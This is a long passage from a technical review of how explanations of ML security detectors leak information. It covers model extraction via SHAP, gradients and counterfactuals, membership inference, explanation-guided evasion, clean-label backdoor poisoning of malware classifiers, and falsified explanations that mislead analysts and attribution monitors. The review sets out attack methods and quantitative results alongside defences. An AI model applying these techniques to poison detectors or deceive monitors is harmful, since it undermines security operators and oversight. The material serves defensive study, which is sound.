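An attacker with 100 accounts could stay below any sensible limit on refusals per account. Four refusals in 2,000 prompts would happen by chance in about 2% of ordinary accounts, or 20,000 accounts on a service with a million. To find the attacker's 100 accounts among those, the operator has to analyse refused prompts in batches, across accounts, and look for variations on the same request. Similar wording is a weak guide because many businesses send thousands of prompts from one template, and an attacker can express the same request in very different words. The comparison therefore needs an encoder that represents what a prompt asks for.

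## What an explanation reveals to an attacker

Stateful detection works because an attacker who sees only verdicts usually has to send many similar queries. Explanations can give the attacker the same information in far fewer queries. If the detector is simple enough, the attacker can copy it exactly from two explanations.

### Copying a linear detector

A linear detector computes

score = w·x + b,

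where x is the list of an item's features, w is the list of their weights, and w·x multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The toy detector from the first section has this form, with weights of 0.30, 0.05 and −0.20.

Some explanation methods return the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each feature. In a linear detector, the gradient is the weight vector w for every input, so one gradient reveals all the weights. An attacker who also sees the score for an input x can subtract w·x from it to get the bias b.

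SHAP attributions take one more query. In symbols, the first section's rule for independent features is

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the feature's average. The attacker knows neither wᵢ nor μᵢ, but a second item with a different value x′ᵢ has the same average, so subtraction removes it:

wᵢ = (φᵢ − φ′ᵢ)/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

Suppose the attacker submits a packed, unsigned file with eight sensitive imports, then an unpacked, signed file with three.

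| Feature | First file | Contribution | Second file | Contribution | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packed | 1 | 0.27 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.30/1 = 0.30 |
| Sensitive imports | 8 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.25/5 = 0.05 |
| Signed | 0 | 0.14 | 1 | −0.06 | 0.20/(−1) = −0.20 |

The attacker can also calculate the averages from μᵢ = xᵢ − φᵢ/wᵢ, and so learns that 10% of the comparison files are packed and 70% are signed. Two explanations are enough for any number of features, if the two items differ in every one.

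An attacker learns much less from verdicts alone. The toy detector has 44 possible inputs, and it flags four of them: packed, unsigned files with seven or more sensitive imports. An attacker who tried all 44 could predict every verdict but wouldn't know the weights. For example, every verdict would be the same if the signature's weight were −0.40 instead of −0.20.

With thousands of features, nobody can try every combination. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 result by Lowd and Meek that verdicts still reveal a linear boundary approximately if the features are continuous. The attacker can search along one feature at a time, with each query halving the interval that contains the boundary. Ten queries per feature narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. For a detector with 2,381 features, that is nearly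 24,000 queries.

In practice, an attacker submits files rather than lists of numbers, so they need to know what the features are to build files with the right values. EMBER's features are public, but a security company may keep its detector's features secret. In that case, an explanation that names the features helps the attacker, even if they calculate nothing from it.

### Gradients of neural networks

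Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended the gradient attack to a network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(aᵢ·x, 0), summed over h hidden units.

Each unit contributes nothing on one side of a flat boundary and a linear amount on the other. Between these boundaries the network is linear and its gradient is constant. The attack moves along a random line through input space and finds each place where the gradient jumps, again by repeated halving. The change in the gradient at each jump gives the weights of the unit whose boundary was crossed, except for their sign. Once the attacker has found all h jumps, they can find the signs by solving a set of linear equations built from the network's outputs.

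This takes on the order of h log h queries, regardless of the number of features. A network with 100 hidden units and 2,381 features has 238,200 parameters. Each ordinary query returns one number, so an attacker without gradients needs on the order of 240,000 queries. With gradients, h log h is about 460, though the omitted constant could raise the real figure to a few thousand. The proof assumes exact gradients, a single hidden layer and linearly independent weight vectors. The last assumption rules out networks with more hidden units than features.

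For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, the copy of a convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries without gradients. Those 1,000 queries returned the network's output, so the gap would probably be wider for a service that returns only verdicts. Copying the same type of network on CIFAR-10 took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without.

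The saving shrank to about tenfold for two deeper networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18. It nearly disappeared when the researchers used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11. However, the attack could work without knowledge of the data. With random noise as input, 10 gradient queries produced a digit classifier with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 ordinary queries produced one with 71%.

None of this applies directly to the tree-based models common in malware detection. A decision tree's score stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Counterfactuals are more useful to an attacker against trees.

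### Counterfactuals locate the boundary

The nearest input with a different verdict lies on the decision boundary or just across it. Suppose a linear detector flags items when 3x₁ + 4x₂ is above 10. The nearest boundary point to the item (4, 2), by straight-line distance, is (2.8, 0.4). The difference between them is (1.2, 1.6). It has the same 3:4 ratio as the weights because the shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it. The attacker can therefore work out the whole boundary from one counterfactual, which gives both a point on the boundary and its direction.

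Otto and colleagues prove that one query is enough to recover the boundary for any smooth measure of distance. Many counterfactual methods instead measure distance by adding up the changes to each feature, because people find it easier to act on an explanation that changes only a few. Under that measure, the nearest boundary point to (4, 2) is (4, −0.5), which changes only the second feature. This shows where the boundary crosses the line on which the first feature is 4, and that the second weight is at least as large as the first. Recovering the boundary under this measure may take one more query than there are features.

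The table compares these answers for a linear detector with 2,381 continuous features that the attacker can set freely.

| Answer to each query | Queries | What the attacker recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | About 24,000 | The boundary, approximately |
| Score | 2,382 | All weights |
| Counterfactual, sum of changes | Up to 2,382 | The boundary, exactly |
| SHAP attribution | 2 | All weights and feature averages |
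| Gradient and score | 1 | All weights |
| Counterfactual, straight-line distance | 1 | The boundary, exactly |

The counterfactual rows assume a service that always returns the exact nearest point. They also don't cover yes-or-no features such as packing, because Otto and colleagues allow every feature to take any value.

Exact recovery is possible for trees too. The method of Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, works as follows:

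1. Start with the whole input space and query its centre.
2. Ask for the nearest counterfactual. Each feature that changes reveals a threshold in the tree.
3. Divide the space at that threshold and repeat the process in each part.
4. Stop dividing a part when it contains no counterfactual, because every input there gets the same verdict.

In their example, both features run from 0 to 1. The centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), so the tree has a threshold at 0.4 on the second feature. When the process finishes, the copy gives the same verdict as the original on every possible input. An attacker who runs out of queries earlier still has a usable approximation.

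Khouna and colleagues recovered decision trees and random forests in this way, often with orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an earlier exact attack on single trees. They trained the random forests on a criminal-justice dataset with five features. A malware detector would be far harder to copy exactly. Ten features with five thresholds each divide the input space into about 60 million boxes, and in the worst case the attack has to visit all of them. The attacker must also be able to request the nearest counterfactual within a chosen region, which few commercial services are likely to allow.

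### Training an approximate copy

An approximate copy of a model may be enough for an attacker. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, queried neural networks and trained a surrogate model on the returned predictions and counterfactuals. The table shows how often the surrogate agreed with a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, when the attacker did not know the network's architecture.

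| What the attacker knows about the data | 100 queries | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 89.0% | 92.2% | 93.4% | 94.9% |
| Each feature's distribution separately | 86.2% | 90.0% | 92.1% | 93.5% |
| Nothing | 81.6% | 83.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

A surrogate trained on 8,059 predictions without counterfactuals agreed with the target model only 81.3% of the time, even though that attacker knew the full distribution. However, this surrogate is a weak baseline because its accuracy was 76.1%, about what a model would achieve by predicting the lower income for everyone.

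Agreement would be even less informative for a security detector. In the million-file example, the detector raises 1,949 alerts a day, so a "copy" that never raised an alert would agree with it on 99.8% of files. A useful test has to measure agreement separately on the files the detector flags.

The attack would also be hard to notice. Aïvodji and colleagues chose their queries in advance, without looking at earlier answers, so the queries need not have the similarity that stateful detection looks for. They note that an attacker could send the whole set at once or divide it among several accounts. A few hundred ordinary-looking items would not stand out in most services' traffic.

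Attackers can use attributions to choose their next query. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, a September 2026 review of 25 studies by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, describes their own earlier attack, AUTOLYCUS, which uses LIME or SHAP to decide which features to change. It needed 100 queries to closely copy a logistic regression model for breast cancer data. Copying complex trees required more varied starting data, and attributions for individual pixels were not informative enough to copy image classifiers.

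The review's tables mark only one study, by Kuppa and Le-Khac (2021), as using security data. They attacked gradient-boosted trees and neural networks, using counterfactuals to add examples from both classes to the attacker's data. According to *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), the attack queries the target repeatedly to approximate its training data, then uses distillation, which trains the copy to reproduce the target's outputs. Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack outperformed both an attack that used predictions alone and one that used distillation without counterfactuals.

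Boosted trees are a standard choice for malware detection, so this result is closer to practice than the others. But to prepare an evasion, an attacker needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the detector. The review lists the copy's accuracy as the measure of success, and an accurate copy may still classify particular files differently from the detector.

### Five routes to the attacker

So far, the attacker has received explanations directly from the service. Oksuz and colleagues identify this as one of five routes:

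- The service returns the explanation in response to the attacker's own query, as when a scanning portal lists the reasons for a verdict.
- The attacker derives the explanation from ordinary outputs. In the toy detector, submitting a file with and without a signature changes the score by 0.20, which is the signature's weight. Switching off explanations does not close this route.
- An explanation intended for another user leaks, perhaps through a stolen case file or a forwarded report.
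- The attacker has privileged access to the model or its training data, as an employee or contractor might.
- The operator publishes an explanation of the whole model, such as a surrogate decision tree. No later limit on queries can take it back.

A leaked explanation can expose the item as well as the detector. Suppose an attacker who has copied the toy detector steals a report that lists contributions of 0.27 for packing, 0.30 for imports and 0.14 for the missing signature. Rearranging the SHAP formula gives

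xᵢ = μᵢ + φᵢ/wᵢ,

so the file is packed, has eight sensitive imports and is unsigned. In a bank's fraud report, the same calculation could reveal details of a customer's payment. Luo and others demonstrated a more general version on explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They used their own queries to learn how inputs relate to attributions, then reconstructed other users' inputs from their reports. The target's data need not have been in the training set, so protecting the training data does not prevent this.

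"Black-box" is a poor description of an attacker's access because a service can keep its parameters secret and still return gradients that reveal them.

### Identifying training data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular item was in a model's training data. A malware author could use it to check whether a security company already had a certain sample, and someone attacking a bank's fraud detector might learn whose payments the bank used for training.

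The attack can use the distance to a counterfactual. Training may push the decision boundary away from the training items, so an unusually distant counterfactual suggests that the item was in the training data. Pawelczyk and others tested this with one counterfactual per record. Their best-known result is an AUC of 0.679 (0.5 is chance) on a home-loan dataset. The attack found 5.13% of members at a threshold that wrongly identified 1% of non-members as members. Oksuz and colleagues report that several tests on income and diabetes data were close to chance.

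Liu and others got much stronger results on images by altering the pixels that an explanation marked as most or least important and watching how the classifier's confidence changed. Their attack had an AUC of 0.915 to 0.931 and found 2.2% to 3.7% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The low false positive rates matter because of the base-rate effect described earlier. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 items, of which 1,000 were in the training data. At the rates in the home-loan result, the attacker would correctly identify 51 training items and wrongly flag 90 others. With the image attack at its best, the attacker would correctly identify 37 and wrongly flag only 9, and so could be fairly confident about the flagged items but would learn little about the rest.

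In *XposedMIA*, Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026) reduced the attack to one query per item. They used the linear model that LIME fits around an item to estimate the item's distance from the boundary. The attacker first needs about 30 to 100 items whose membership is known, to decide which distances indicate a member. The success rate reached 0.95 in the best case, but an overall success rate does not show how many members the attack would find at a very low false positive rate. Hamdache and colleagues note that Shokri and others earlier obtained no useful membership signal from LIME, so an explanation that resists one attack may be vulnerable to another.

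### How much the explanation adds

A successful attack with explanations does not prove that the explanations were responsible. Oksuz and colleagues define marginal leakage as the difference between the same attacker's success with and without them:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q).

M measures the success of attack A. The attacker receives the prediction o and possibly the explanation e, has background knowledge K and can send Q queries. Everything else has to stay the same when comparing the attack's success with and without e.

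How much an explanation reveals beyond the scores depends heavily on the number of queries. For the linear detector with 2,381 features, an attacker can recover all the weights from two queries with SHAP attributions, but at most one weight from two queries with scores alone, a difference of nearly 100 percentage points in the share of weights recovered. With 2,382 queries, the difference is zero because the scores alone are enough to recover all the weights. Explanations therefore add the most risk where attackers can make few queries, including in services that rely on query limits for protection.

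According to the review, many studies change more than the explanation, so their headline results can overstate how much the explanation helped. Liu and others, for example, also introduced a new method of altering images, which did much better than older attacks even without explanations. In Aïvodji and colleagues' income experiment, counterfactuals gave the surrogate a more balanced mix of high and low earners to train on. An attacker without explanations could have got some of that benefit by giving the rarer class more weight in training.

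A better-controlled study by Yan and others trained image classifiers to match a target's predictions, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10. Such comparisons can depend on whether they count requests or model runs, since a single request for a SHAP or LIME explanation may make the service run its model many times.

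Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe. SHAP can reveal every weight of a linear detector but was of little use for copying image classifiers pixel by pixel. Processed gradients helped one attack more on simpler image datasets than on CIFAR-10. The risk depends on whether the explanation preserves the information a particular attack needs, and on what the attacker can already get without the explanation.

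An operator can measure this by attacking its own detector twice, once with the explanations and once without. Both attacks should use the same data, methods and number of queries, and that number should match what an outsider could realistically send. If the service offers both attributions and counterfactuals, the test should also combine them, because an attacker would.

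## Explanations used to evade or poison detectors

An attacker can use a detector's explanations to evade it without copying the whole detector. An attribution ranks the features behind a verdict, so the attacker can work down the ranking to find one they can change without breaking the malware or network attack. For the toy detector's alert, sensitive imports contribute 0.30, packing 0.27 and the missing signature 0.14. The program probably needs its imports, and a valid signature may be hard to get, but unpacking the file lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.60, below the threshold of 0.80.

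The attacker cannot predict the exact effect of a change from the ranking. Unpacking the file lowers the score by 0.30 rather than the attributed 0.27, because the attribution is measured against an average file. The gap can be much larger in a nonlinear detector, so the attacker still has to try different values.

Several research groups have evaded detectors in this way. Their experiments are closer to real attacks if the attacker could have obtained the explanation, from the defender or from a surrogate model, and if the researchers sent the altered traffic.

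### Changing one feature of one packet

Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues (2026), in *When Explanations Help Attackers*, trained a neural network to classify network connections by their first ten packets. The detector uses six features of each packet, which gives it 60 inputs. One feature is the time to live (TTL), a counter that each router reduces by one when it forwards the packet. The data came from InSDN, a public dataset recorded on a virtual test network. The detector's F1 score on ordinary test data was 99.96%.

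The researchers computed SHAP values for 100 malicious connections that the detector had classified correctly. TTL accounted for more than 40% of the attribution for every type of attack, and the fourth packet's TTL was the highest-ranked feature. They then changed the top three features one at a time, in small steps within the permitted range, until the detector's verdict changed.

The researchers tested 100 malicious connections that they had not used for the SHAP analysis. Changing only the fourth packet's TTL flipped the verdict for 94 of them, and changing the second or third feature did not flip the other six. For comparison, the researchers also changed up to three randomly chosen features per connection, again one at a time, and 54% of the connections evaded detection.

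The two rates are not directly comparable. The random test apparently reused the 100 connections from the SHAP analysis, while the 94% rate came from unseen connections. The guided attack could also try many values of a feature, while the random attack changed each chosen feature only once.

The random test also suggests that the detector was easy to evade without any explanation. Whenever the random attack happened to choose the TTL of the second, third, fourth or fifth packet, it succeeded. Some changes to other features always worked too. Suppose that 14 of the 60 inputs could each flip any verdict. The chance of choosing at least one of them in three random attempts would be

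1 − (46 × 45 × 44)/(60 × 59 × 58) = 56%,

which is close to the measured 54%. With ten attempts it would be 95%. On these assumptions, the explanation would save the attacker only a handful of attempts per connection.

The dataset probably made the TTL unusually important. Most benign connections had a TTL of 128 in the fourth packet, and no malicious connection did. Many computers use 128 as their starting value, so the detector may have learned to recognise the machines that produced the benign traffic. Real customers and attackers use a wider mix of systems, and a detector trained on their traffic would have less reason to rely on this feature. (Strangely, the attack had to raise the TTL well above 128, rather than to 128, before the verdict flipped.)

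Mangiacapre and colleagues computed the explanations on their own model with DeepSHAP, which needs access to the model's internals. An outsider could do this only with a stolen copy of the detector or a good surrogate. They also edited recorded feature values rather than sending altered packets, and an attacker could not make all of these edits on a real network. Changing the second packet's TTL flipped every verdict in one test, but in a TCP connection that packet normally comes from the server, so an attacker connecting to the server does not control it.

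### Sending the altered attacks

Okada, Jmila and colleagues (2025), in *Xai-driven black-box adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors*, actually sent their altered traffic. Their attack also no longer needed access to the model's internals. An earlier version did because it used integrated gradients, but the new one used KernelSHAP, which needs only inputs and scores.

The researchers applied KernelSHAP to attacks that the detectors had missed, to find which features had helped them evade detection. From the highest-ranked features, they chose one that an attacker could change with little effect on the others. They then changed that feature in two attacks, a password-guessing attack and one that injects a script into a web page, and ran them between virtual machines. Both attacks still worked. They tested each attack on two detectors, and the evasion rate was 95.7% in one of the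 four tests and 100% in the other three.

In this case the attacker produced the explanation through their own analysis, so the defender would not have had to release one. The attacker still needs the detector's scores, which Okada and colleagues acknowledge real attackers often cannot see. A company's intrusion detector normally reports to its staff, not to the sender of the traffic. The researchers had also fine-tuned both detectors on traffic from their own test network. They did not compare their method with others, so the experiment does not show how much the explanations contributed to its success.

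An older botnet study had an even higher success rate but was less realistic. In *Adversarial Explainability*, Alani, Mashatan and Miri (2023) set the frame length, the total size of a packet as sent, to the same value in all 228,251 malicious records. Their detector had caught 99.7% of malicious packets in testing but caught none of the altered ones. They call this a black-box attack, although they ran SHAP's tree explainer on the trained model itself. They edited records and sent no traffic. The detector also used the length of the IP packet inside the frame. They left that length unchanged, so some altered records may describe packets that would not normally occur on a network.

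### Hiding a trigger in correctly labelled files

Attackers can also use attributions to plan a poisoning attack. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) considers security companies that train detectors on files from public feeds. Anyone can submit files to these feeds, but antivirus engines supply the labels, so the attacker cannot mark malware as harmless.

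The attacker instead adds a trigger, a particular combination of feature values, to harmless programs and submits them. The antivirus engines correctly label the programs as harmless, and the company trains its detector on them. The detector learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software, so the attacker can then add it to malware.

The attack works because the added files change how often the trigger appears in each class. Suppose a training set of 600,000 files contains the trigger in 10 harmless files and 20 malicious ones. If the attacker gets 6,000 harmless files with the trigger into the set, 6,010 of the 6,030 files with it (99.7%) are harmless. Every label is correct, but the training data no longer represent the files the detector will scan once the attacker starts adding the trigger to malware.

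An attacker can use attributions to choose a trigger that the detector will learn. Severi and colleagues summed each feature's absolute SHAP values over many files to find the most influential features, then chose a value for each one. Rare values have a strong effect because few other files link them to a different label, but they also make the poisoned files stand out. A stealthier method chooses a value typical of harmless software, keeps only the files that have it, and chooses the next feature and value from those. The finished trigger therefore resembles a combination found in real programs.

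Researchers poisoned 6,000 files, or 1% of a boosted-tree detector's training set, with a trigger of eight features out of 2,351. The detector then caught fewer than 3% of the malicious files with the trigger. An unpoisoned detector had caught all of these files before the researchers added the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average, so a normal accuracy test would probably not reveal the attack. Even with 0.25% of the data poisoned, the detector missed more than half of the malware with the trigger.

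This attacker could change any feature and had full access to the model and its training data. The attack was considerably weaker under more realistic limits, again with boosted trees and 1% of the data poisoned.

| What the attacker can change | Source of the explanations | Malware with the trigger that the detector still caught |
|---|---|---|
| Any feature | The detector itself | Under 3% |
| 17 features | Queries to the detector | 44.6% |
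| 17 features | A surrogate model | 54.5% |
| 17 features, with the stealthier trigger | A surrogate trained on a fifth of the data | About 89% |

The 17 features are the ones the researchers' tool could reliably edit in Windows programs. In every row, the attacker computes the explanations, so withholding the operator's explanations would not stop the attack.

Severi and colleagues also built triggers into real programs, using 100 harmless and 100 malicious files for each of two detectors. Some files could not take the trigger, mostly because they were already too large. All the harmless programs that took the trigger kept their harmless label when the researchers ran them in an isolated environment. Of the altered malware, 61% to 66% still behaved maliciously. An attacker who writes new programs to suit the trigger might do better.

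### Better triggers and partial defences

In the original study, the best defence was an isolation forest, an algorithm that flags items that are easy to separate from the rest, applied to the 32 most important features. Against the trigger made from rare values, it removed all 6,000 poisoned files and about 11,000 clean ones, and the retrained boosted-tree detector caught 99% of the malware with the trigger. Against the stealthier trigger, it found only 204 of the 6,000 poisoned files. But that trigger did little damage when limited to the 17 editable features, since the poisoned detector still caught 83% of the malware that contained it.

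*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that attackers can make a backdoor both stealthy and highly effective. The study compared harmless carrier files chosen at random with carriers that resembled malware. The table gives the results for boosted trees on 64-bit Windows files from EMBER2024, with 1% of the data poisoned. Success is the share of malware that a clean detector would catch but the poisoned one misses once the malware contains the trigger.

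| Trigger values | Success, random carriers | Success, malware-like carriers | Malware-like carriers removed by the isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 15.7% | 99.1% | 100% |
| The original stealthier method | 7.2% | 72.3% | 2.6% |
| Low attribution, often found together | 11.4% | 98.9% | 10.3% |
| Near the top of the usual range | 9.7% | 92.7% | 29.1% |

The success rates apply before any filtering. The third method had almost the same success rate as rare values, and the filter missed about 90% of its poisoned files. This method was less consistent on the older EMBER 2018 data, where its success rate averaged 79% with a standard deviation of 19 points over three runs.

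Utomo and colleagues changed feature values but did not build the triggers into programs. Xin, Zhang and colleagues (*RAMP*, 2026) warn that such triggers may work less well in real executables, where one change can force others. Their own attack alters real programs without using explanations, and they report that representative defences gave limited protection against it.

Other defences have done better in particular settings. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that groups the harmless training data by their most important features. It assumes that the largest group is clean, trains a model on that group and the malicious data, and gradually adds the groups that are easiest for the model to classify. Poisoned groups should be among the last added, because a clean model does not associate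 the trigger with harmless items. On network data, discarding the last 20% of groups cut the attack's success to between 0% and 6.45%. This also removed some useful clean data, and the resulting detectors had F1 scores of 86% to 97%.

A company that has already trained or bought a poisoned neural network can try to repair it. In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) look for neurons that behave differently when the trigger is present, then fine-tune the network on clean data to reduce those neurons' influence. They report that clean data equal to 1% of the training set was enough to cut attack success from 100% to almost 0%, including for the explanation-guided attack. The method does not apply to boosted trees, which have no neurons. Verified clean data may also be expensive, because experts have to check security samples for tampering.

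### The Proofpoint email scores

Proofpoint's commercial email filter leaked its spam scores by adding them to the headers of the messages it processed. Researchers collected these scores, trained a copy of the spam model on them, and used the copy to learn how to write emails that would score better. According to the AI Vulnerability Database, AVID (2023), they used what they learned to bypass the live system. They presented the work at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019, and the case is listed as CVE-2019-20634 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

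The headers contained scores, not formal explanations. The researchers extracted the equivalent of an explanation from their own surrogate model. Outsiders could obtain the scores because some customers' mail servers responded to emails sent to nonexistent addresses with error messages that included the headers.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company makes several points in its defence:

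- The copied score was an interim result that the product did not use directly to block spam.
- Proofpoint updates its spam rules every five minutes.
- Most customers also use a newer engine that updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient.
- The affected engine detects only spam, and other engines look for malware.

These points limit what an attacker could do with the copy. An interim score can still help an attacker if it tends to rise and fall with the final score, and frequent updates make a copy obsolete only if they change the patterns it has learned. Proofpoint says all versions of its Email Protection product were affected. Neither the company nor AVID gives a success rate, so it is hard to judge how well the attack worked.

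Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to non-existent recipients before it reaches a server that would return an error message. It also let them leave the score header out of all messages. Customers mainly used the header to see the scores in other systems, and the company said removing it would not make the filter less effective.

### How likely are criminals to do this?

There is very little evidence that criminals use SHAP or other formal explanation methods to evade or poison detectors. Researchers carried out all the attacks described above, mostly on detectors they had trained themselves. Criminals also have simpler methods, such as the repeated testing on public scanners described earlier.

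Poisoning is particularly hard. Severi and colleagues say that companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs to train a good detector, so poisoning 1% of them would take at least 100,000 files. An attacker might need fewer if the company updates its detector on a smaller batch of recent files, but would still have to get them into the right feed and past any screening. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023), which proposes a poisoning attack, acknowledges that poisoning security data is "often remarkably difficult" because the features constrain each other.

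The lack of known cases is weak evidence that criminals do not use these methods, because an attacker can work on a surrogate model and a successful evasion looks like any other missed attack. The operator can run the same test on its own detector by changing the highest-ranked features one at a time and counting how many verdicts flip. If changing one feature that attackers control flips most verdicts, the detector needs fixing even if its explanations never leak.

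## Falsifying explanations to mislead analysts and monitors

An attacker who cannot stop a detector from raising an alert may still change the reasons the analyst reads. If the explanation of a true alert points to something innocent, the analyst may close the case. A falsified explanation could also get a bad model through an audit, or hide a change from a monitor that tracks attributions. Researchers have falsified explanations mostly for image classifiers and models of tabular data about people. Evidence from security detectors is scarcer, and much of it concerns language models that write out their reasons.

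### A stable score with an unstable explanation

Let f(x) be the score of an item x and g(x) its explanation. The attacker looks for an altered item x′ that meets these conditions:

- x′ is close to x. In a security setting, it must also still do what x did.
- The verdict stays the same, and f(x′) ≈ f(x).
- g(x′) is far from g(x), or close to some explanation that the attacker has chosen.

All three are possible together because many explanations depend on the slope of the score, which can change abruptly where the score does not. Suppose a detector uses two features, each scaled from 0 to 1: how random a file's bytes look (x₁) and how many sensitive functions it imports (x₂). The score is the larger of the two, and the threshold is 0.70. The graph of this score is two flat slopes that meet in a fold where x₁ = x₂, and a tiny change in its features can move a file across the fold.

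| File | x₁ | x₂ | Score | Gradient | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | (1, 0) | (0.41, 0.40) |
| Altered | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | (0, 1) | (0.40, 0.41) |

The gradient explanation first attributes everything to the random-looking bytes, then everything to the imports. The SHAP values, which here compare each file with one that scores 0 on both features, hardly change, but an analyst who sees only the top-ranked feature would still see a different one.

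According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the gradient explanations of many neural networks are easy to manipulate because these networks have a large number of such folds.

### Altering the input

Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, credit Ghorbani and others with the first attack of this kind. The attack changes an image in small steps, each in the direction that alters the explanation fastest, while limiting the total change and keeping the predicted class the same. Dombrowski and others showed in 2019 that an attacker could steer the explanation towards a chosen target. Both attacks need the model's gradients, so an outsider would first have to steal or copy the model.

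*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes a newer attack that needs only the model's predictions and explanations. The attacker takes a second image that the classifier confidently assigns to the original image's second most likely class, uses its explanation to find its most important pixels, and faintly blends their values into the original. The table compares how much this attack and random noise changed the explanations from DeepLIFT SHAP, an approximation of SHAP for neural networks. The change is the sum of all the differences as a percentage of the original explanation's total size, so it can exceed 100%.

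| Blend strength and share of important values used | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B16, attack | ViT-B16, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, top 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| 3%, top 5% | 27.2% | 29.1% | 54.2% | 23.2% |
| 9%, top 20% | 78.2% | 69.0% | 149.0% | 85.6% |

The classifier's confidence in its original answer changed by less than one percentage point in the first two rows and by about five in the third. On ViT-B16, a transformer, the attack clearly damaged the explanations more than noise did. On ResNet-18, an older type of network, noise did more damage than the attack at the two smallest settings shown. Those explanations were fragile enough to change without a clever attack, so a large change in an explanation is weak evidence of an attack.

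Pesce and colleagues suggest that their method could work on other kinds of data, but they tested it only on images. A malware author cannot blend two programs like two photographs, and can reliably edit only some features. Tree-based detectors also have gradients of zero almost everywhere, so the fold in the example does not apply to them directly. The claim that an analyst would dismiss a true malware alert because of such an attack is an inference from image experiments, and it assumes that the analyst relies more on the explanation than on the file.

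### Altering the model

Someone who controls the detector itself, such as a dishonest supplier or an intruder in the training system, can falsify its explanations much more widely. Slack and others demonstrated this in 2020 against LIME and KernelSHAP. The artificial variations of an item that both methods send to the model often look unlike real data, so a model can learn to recognise them:

model(x) = biased rule, if x looks real; innocent rule, if x looks artificial.

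The explanation then describes the harmless rule, even though the model applies the biased rule to real people. The original tests used data such as the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. *SHLIME* (2025) reproduces some of these tests.

A supplier could use the same method to sell a security detector that passes any file with a secret marker but ignores the marker on the artificial samples that LIME generates. An auditor who used LIME would then find no sign that the marker mattered. This scenario is inferred from experiments on tabular data, though the mechanism does not depend on what the data describe.

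Noppel and others (2023) combined falsified explanations with backdoor triggers. Baniecki and Biecek distinguish three versions of the attack.

| Version | Verdict when the trigger is present | Explanation when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling | Unchanged | Changed |
| Red herring | Changed | Changed, to draw attention elsewhere |
| Full disguise | Changed | About the same as without the trigger |

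Noppel and others worked mainly with images, but they also carried out a red-herring attack on a malware classifier, so this is one of the few attribution attacks demonstrated on a security task. However, a file that passes because of a backdoor raises no alert, so an analyst would normally see its explanation only when auditing unflagged files.

Exact SHAP values make an attack harder to disguise fully because, together with the base value, they must add up to the score. If a trigger lowers the toy detector's score from 0.90 to 0.30 and the base value stays at 0.19, the contributions must add up to 0.11 instead of 0.71. The attacker could keep the features in the same order but couldn't keep all their values the same, so a monitor that compares only rankings would miss the change.

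Attribution monitors are also vulnerable because they need new reference explanations after every retraining. If an attacker has tampered with the retrained model, the reference is false too, so the monitor compares falsified explanations with each other and finds no change. This follows from how the monitors work, but none of the experiments above tested it on a live monitor.

### Altering the comparison data

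Because SHAP contributions depend on the comparison population, an attacker can change the explanation without modifying the file or the detector. For example, they could raise the share of packed files in the toy detector's comparison data from 10% to 90%.

| | Base value | Packing | Imports | No signature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparison files | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
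| Altered comparison files | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.90 |

Packing falls from a close second to a distant last. Many operators keep a small, fixed comparison sample to save computing time. If it holds 100 files, an insider needs to replace only 80 of them. If the operator instead uses all recent traffic, an outsider would have to add eight million packed files a day in the million-file example.

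Baniecki and Biecek cite five studies that altered the data behind an explanation in ways like this. An operator can guard against crude versions by storing a checksum of the comparison sample and watching the base value, which more than doubles in this example. Neither measure helps if the sample was already biased when the operator first stored it.

### Errors that nobody planted

Explanations of security detectors can be badly wrong even without an attacker. In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) ran several explanation methods twice on the same items with different random seeds and measured what share of the ten most important features appeared in both runs.

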